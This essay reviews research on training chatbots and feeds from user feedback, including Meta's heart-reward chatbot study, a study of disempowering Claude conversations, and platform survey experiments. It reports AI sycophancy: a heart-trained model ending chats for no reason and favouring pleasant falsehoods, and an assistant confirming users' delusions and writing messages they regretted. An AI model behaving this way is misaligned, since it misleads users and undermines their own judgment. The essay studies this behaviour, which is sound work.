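
Meta published a cleaner test of training on users' reactions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used the hearts that people can attach to answers from the Meta AI chatbot. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

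Only about one answer in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict which answers would get one, and then used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 1,000 answers | Answers containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
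|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1.00 | 0.72% | |
| 0.1 | about 1.10 | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | about 1.28 | 2.8% | −16% |

The training produced up to 28 percent more hearts. The smaller gain of 9.7 percent is less certain. Its margin of error, about 1 to 19 percent, is probably too narrow because the calculation treats messages from the same user as if they came from different people.

The chatbot also became more cheerful and began to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, the most heavily trained version kept saying goodbye. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Han and colleagues found the cause in their data. People often gave a heart to close a conversation warmly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one.

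The goodbyes explain little of the gain. An additional 2 percent or so of the answers contained "bye," and if those were twice as likely to get a heart, they would raise the total by only about 2 percent. Most of the other 26 points probably came from the warmer tone, and the largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Some users may well have wanted a warmer chatbot, but the same reward could also favor pleasant falsehoods, because the model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and gave justified refusals lower scores.

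Han and colleagues describe hearts as implicit feedback, but pressing one is a deliberate act, and in that respect it is more like a rating than a click. A heart can mean "thank you" or "goodbye" as easily as "this was a good answer." Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predicted and actual changes in hearts had a correlation of 0.95, so a company can forecast this reaction closely without knowing what people mean by it.

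### Conversations that people may regret

A thumbs-up is less ambiguous than a heart, but people can give one to an answer that serves them badly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Their central idea is close to reflective endorsement. A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Transcripts rarely reveal what someone's values are, so the study mainly measures disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation has one of these effects:

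| Type of potential | How it arises | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant may lead the user to false beliefs | It confirms her delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgment distortion | The user lets the assistant judge right and wrong for her | She says she trusts only its ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions that depend on her values | She does so in many areas of her life |

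If Ruth asks an assistant to write a message ending a friendship and sends it word for word, the conversation has some potential for action distortion. It disempowered her if the message didn't say what she would have wanted to say. Asking the assistant to fix a spreadsheet formula carries no such risk, even if she forgets how to write formulas herself, because the study counts a loss of skill only if the skill helps her understand the world or live by her values.

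One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation test, more than 95 percent of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because "mild" is within one level of every grade except "severe."

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe potential of any type was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 percent) than in those about software (under 1 percent). It was also more common among users who seemed vulnerable, were attached to the assistant or treated it as an authority.

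In most cases of reality distortion, the user wanted agreement and the assistant gave it. For example, it told people that they were right about being stalked, or that they were prophets. With value judgments, people typically asked whether they or someone else was in the wrong, and the assistant confidently judged a partner based only on the user's account. With actions, it often wrote complete messages, sometimes with instructions on when to send them.

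### Approval and regret

To find out how people felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. This was true of all three types and consistent across subjects, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate personal advice more generously than code.

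The study also found signs that the harm had occurred. In the December sample, 0.048 percent of conversations showed signs that users had adopted false beliefs, and 0.018 percent showed signs that they had acted against their values. Some had sent messages the assistant wrote for them and immediately regretted it. One summary of these conversations includes the quotes "It wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition."

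In the rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up much less often than average when they had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs, and more often than average when they had adopted false beliefs. The low ratings are less informative than the high ones because the researchers often identified those cases by the user's regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. Most people who had come to believe in a conspiracy did not regret it, and some thanked the assistant for opening their eyes. Their approval was sincere but based on false information, so it doesn't meet the standard of informed reflection.

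These figures probably undercount regret. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they would miss a user who sent a message, lost a friend and never mentioned it to Claude. A conversation with high potential may also have done no harm. Someone who asks for a verdict on her partner may already have made up her mind and want help putting her decision into words.

The main limitation of the ratings is that nobody rated an alternative. Ruth might give a thumbs-up to an assistant that wrote her message for her, but she might have rated it just as highly if it had first asked what she wanted to say. Each rating also applies to a whole conversation, and people chose which conversations to rate. The ratings show that people often approve of conversations with this kind of risk, but not that they prefer the risky answer to a safer one. PRISM-X, in which people compared assistants, offers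 better evidence that ratings reward sycophancy.

Sharma and colleagues tested one alternative without users. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over someone's judgment, and generated 32 answers to each. They then picked the best answer using a preference model, which predicts the answers people would favor. This one had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Its picks were about as likely to be disempowering as answers chosen at random. So training on preferences need not make this problem worse, but the usual kind of preference training doesn't solve it.

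The rated conversations also show disempowerment potential rising between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models. The models may have caused some of the rise, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Another possibility is that as models made fewer basic errors, people sent fewer complaints about failed tasks, so personal conversations made up a larger share of those they rated. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these explanations.

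One suggestion is that an assistant that remembers a user's values might distort them less, and that it could check in with her from time to time. OpenAI's experience with memory is a reason for caution, because a record of a user's beliefs can also help a model agree with her.

### What platforms learned by asking

Platforms that run feeds have a longer history of looking for better signals than engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Much of its evidence consists of participants' recollections and leaked documents, so outsiders can't check all of it.

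There is strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. But adding other signals can increase retention further, though the benefit may take time to appear. After YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5 percent at three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising. When Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. A company that judged either change by a two-week test would have made the wrong choice, even if its only goal was to increase use.

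Platforms also ask people directly about individual posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" Five of the seven platforms were already using such surveys. Few people answer, so a platform trains a model to predict what everyone else would say. One platform reported that its predictions typically correlated at only about 0.2 with real answers.

Survey answers depend heavily on wording. People respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. Cunningham and colleagues add that a company can try out questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a change it already wants to make. Former employees have said that Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A survey chosen that way partly reflects the company's values,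 even though users answer it.

Settings also let users say what they want, but on most platforms only a few percent of people use them. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72 percent of users hid the number of likes on posts when they had to opt in, while 35 percent left it hidden when that was the default. Roughly a third of users seem to have accepted whatever Meta chose for them, as many employees did with retirement plans.

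### Newer surveys and their limits

In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention, though several platforms said privately that it could. Two companies have since published randomized tests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the first. Facebook asked randomly chosen viewers how well a short video matched their interests. When its earlier behavior-based rules classed a video as a match, viewers agreed 48.3 percent of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised that to 63.2 percent.

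The second test comes from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, asked viewers whether they were satisfied with a video. The question appeared on about 0.5 percent of views, and viewers answered it fewer than 2 percent of the time, so the company got less than one answer for every 10,000 views. To keep the much larger volume of behavioral data from outweighing these answers, the researchers trained a separate part of the model on the answers, then used that part to adjust the main ranking.

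| Change in the live test | Facebook Reels | Kuaishou (two settings) |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable survey answers | +5.4% | +0.9% and +0.5% |
| Unfavorable survey answers | −6.8% | −0.7% and −1.1% |
| Engagement | +5.2% overall | +0.6% and +0.5% in watch time |
| Retention | Improved | +0.04% in both |

Both companies got better survey answers without losing engagement. This is consistent with the feed experiments in which survey results and engagement conflicted, because these companies added a small survey signal to a ranking that still relied mostly on behavior. They would also have had little reason to launch a version that lost users.

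Who answers a survey may matter as well as what they say. Meta gave more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond. Li and colleagues showed their question only after someone had watched at least seven seconds or half of the video, which left out many of the videos people disliked enough to skip. They also defended the survey by showing that satisfied viewers engaged more than usual. This shows that the answers aren't random, but a survey that agreed perfectly with behavior couldn't be used to correct behavioral data.

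A bigger limitation is that these surveys ask about one video at a time. Ruth could honestly say that each of forty videos was satisfying and still regret the evening. Surveys about people's overall experience would better capture that regret, but Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes move overall satisfaction too little for a test to detect. Effects on broad measures such as well-being are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Small average effects could hide larger ones on a few people, such as someone with an eating disorder whose feed fills with diet videos.

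A survey can also serve the company's target instead of the user's. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked Meta's users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers predicted next-day returns better than engagement or two other surveys did, especially for people with little history on the platform. The target is still behavior, even though the signal is a statement. Someone can expect to return and wish she wouldn't, and given the habits that Allcott and colleagues measured, returning the next day is weak evidence that she is glad she did.

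### Declared interests and clicks in a news app

Many apps ask new users to pick their interests, and users' later clicks are one way to check those choices. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) audited records from a mobile news app from January to June 2026. For 698 users, Park could compare the news categories they had declared an interest in with the articles they opened.

The category a user clicked most was among her declared interests 77 percent of the time. When Park gave each user someone else's declared interests, the figure was 62 percent, and with random lists of the same length, weighted by each category's popularity, it was 55 percent. These baselines are high because one category received 69 percent of all clicks, so any list that includes it will usually match. A user's own list missed her most-clicked category about two fifths less often than another user's list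 did.

Declared interests covered a user's three most-clicked categories less well. Park measured the overlap by dividing the number of categories on both the declared and clicked lists by the number on at least one. If Ruth declares health, politics, travel and food, but mostly opens articles about health, crime and sport, the lists share one category out of six, and the overlap is 0.17. The average overlap was 0.23, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 by chance. Some of the mismatch comes from sparse data, since many users opened only a few articles. Among those with at least five clicks, the overlap was 0.30.

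These figures treat clicks as the right answer, but clicks are an imperfect measure of what users want. A click shows that someone opened an article, not that they read it or were glad they did. About 65 percent of clicks came through headline sections, so clicks may partly reflect which stories were prominent that day. Only 11 percent of the clicks that Park could check were on articles in the user's personalized list for that day, compared with 9 percent expected by chance. Users could also edit their interests, and the app kept only the latest version, so some of the agreement between interests and clicks may come from people updating their interests after noticing what they read.

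If Ruth never declared an interest in crime but opens crime stories every morning, at least three explanations fit the records. She may enjoy crime news and have forgotten to list it. She may have left it out because she wants to read less of it. Or the app may put crime stories at the top of the page, and she opens whatever comes first. The app should show her more crime stories in the first case and fewer in the second, and in the third it should find out what she would open if the page looked different. Park's records don't show which explanation is true, because nobody changed the page to see what she would do, or showed her a feed built from her declared interests and asked whether she liked it better.
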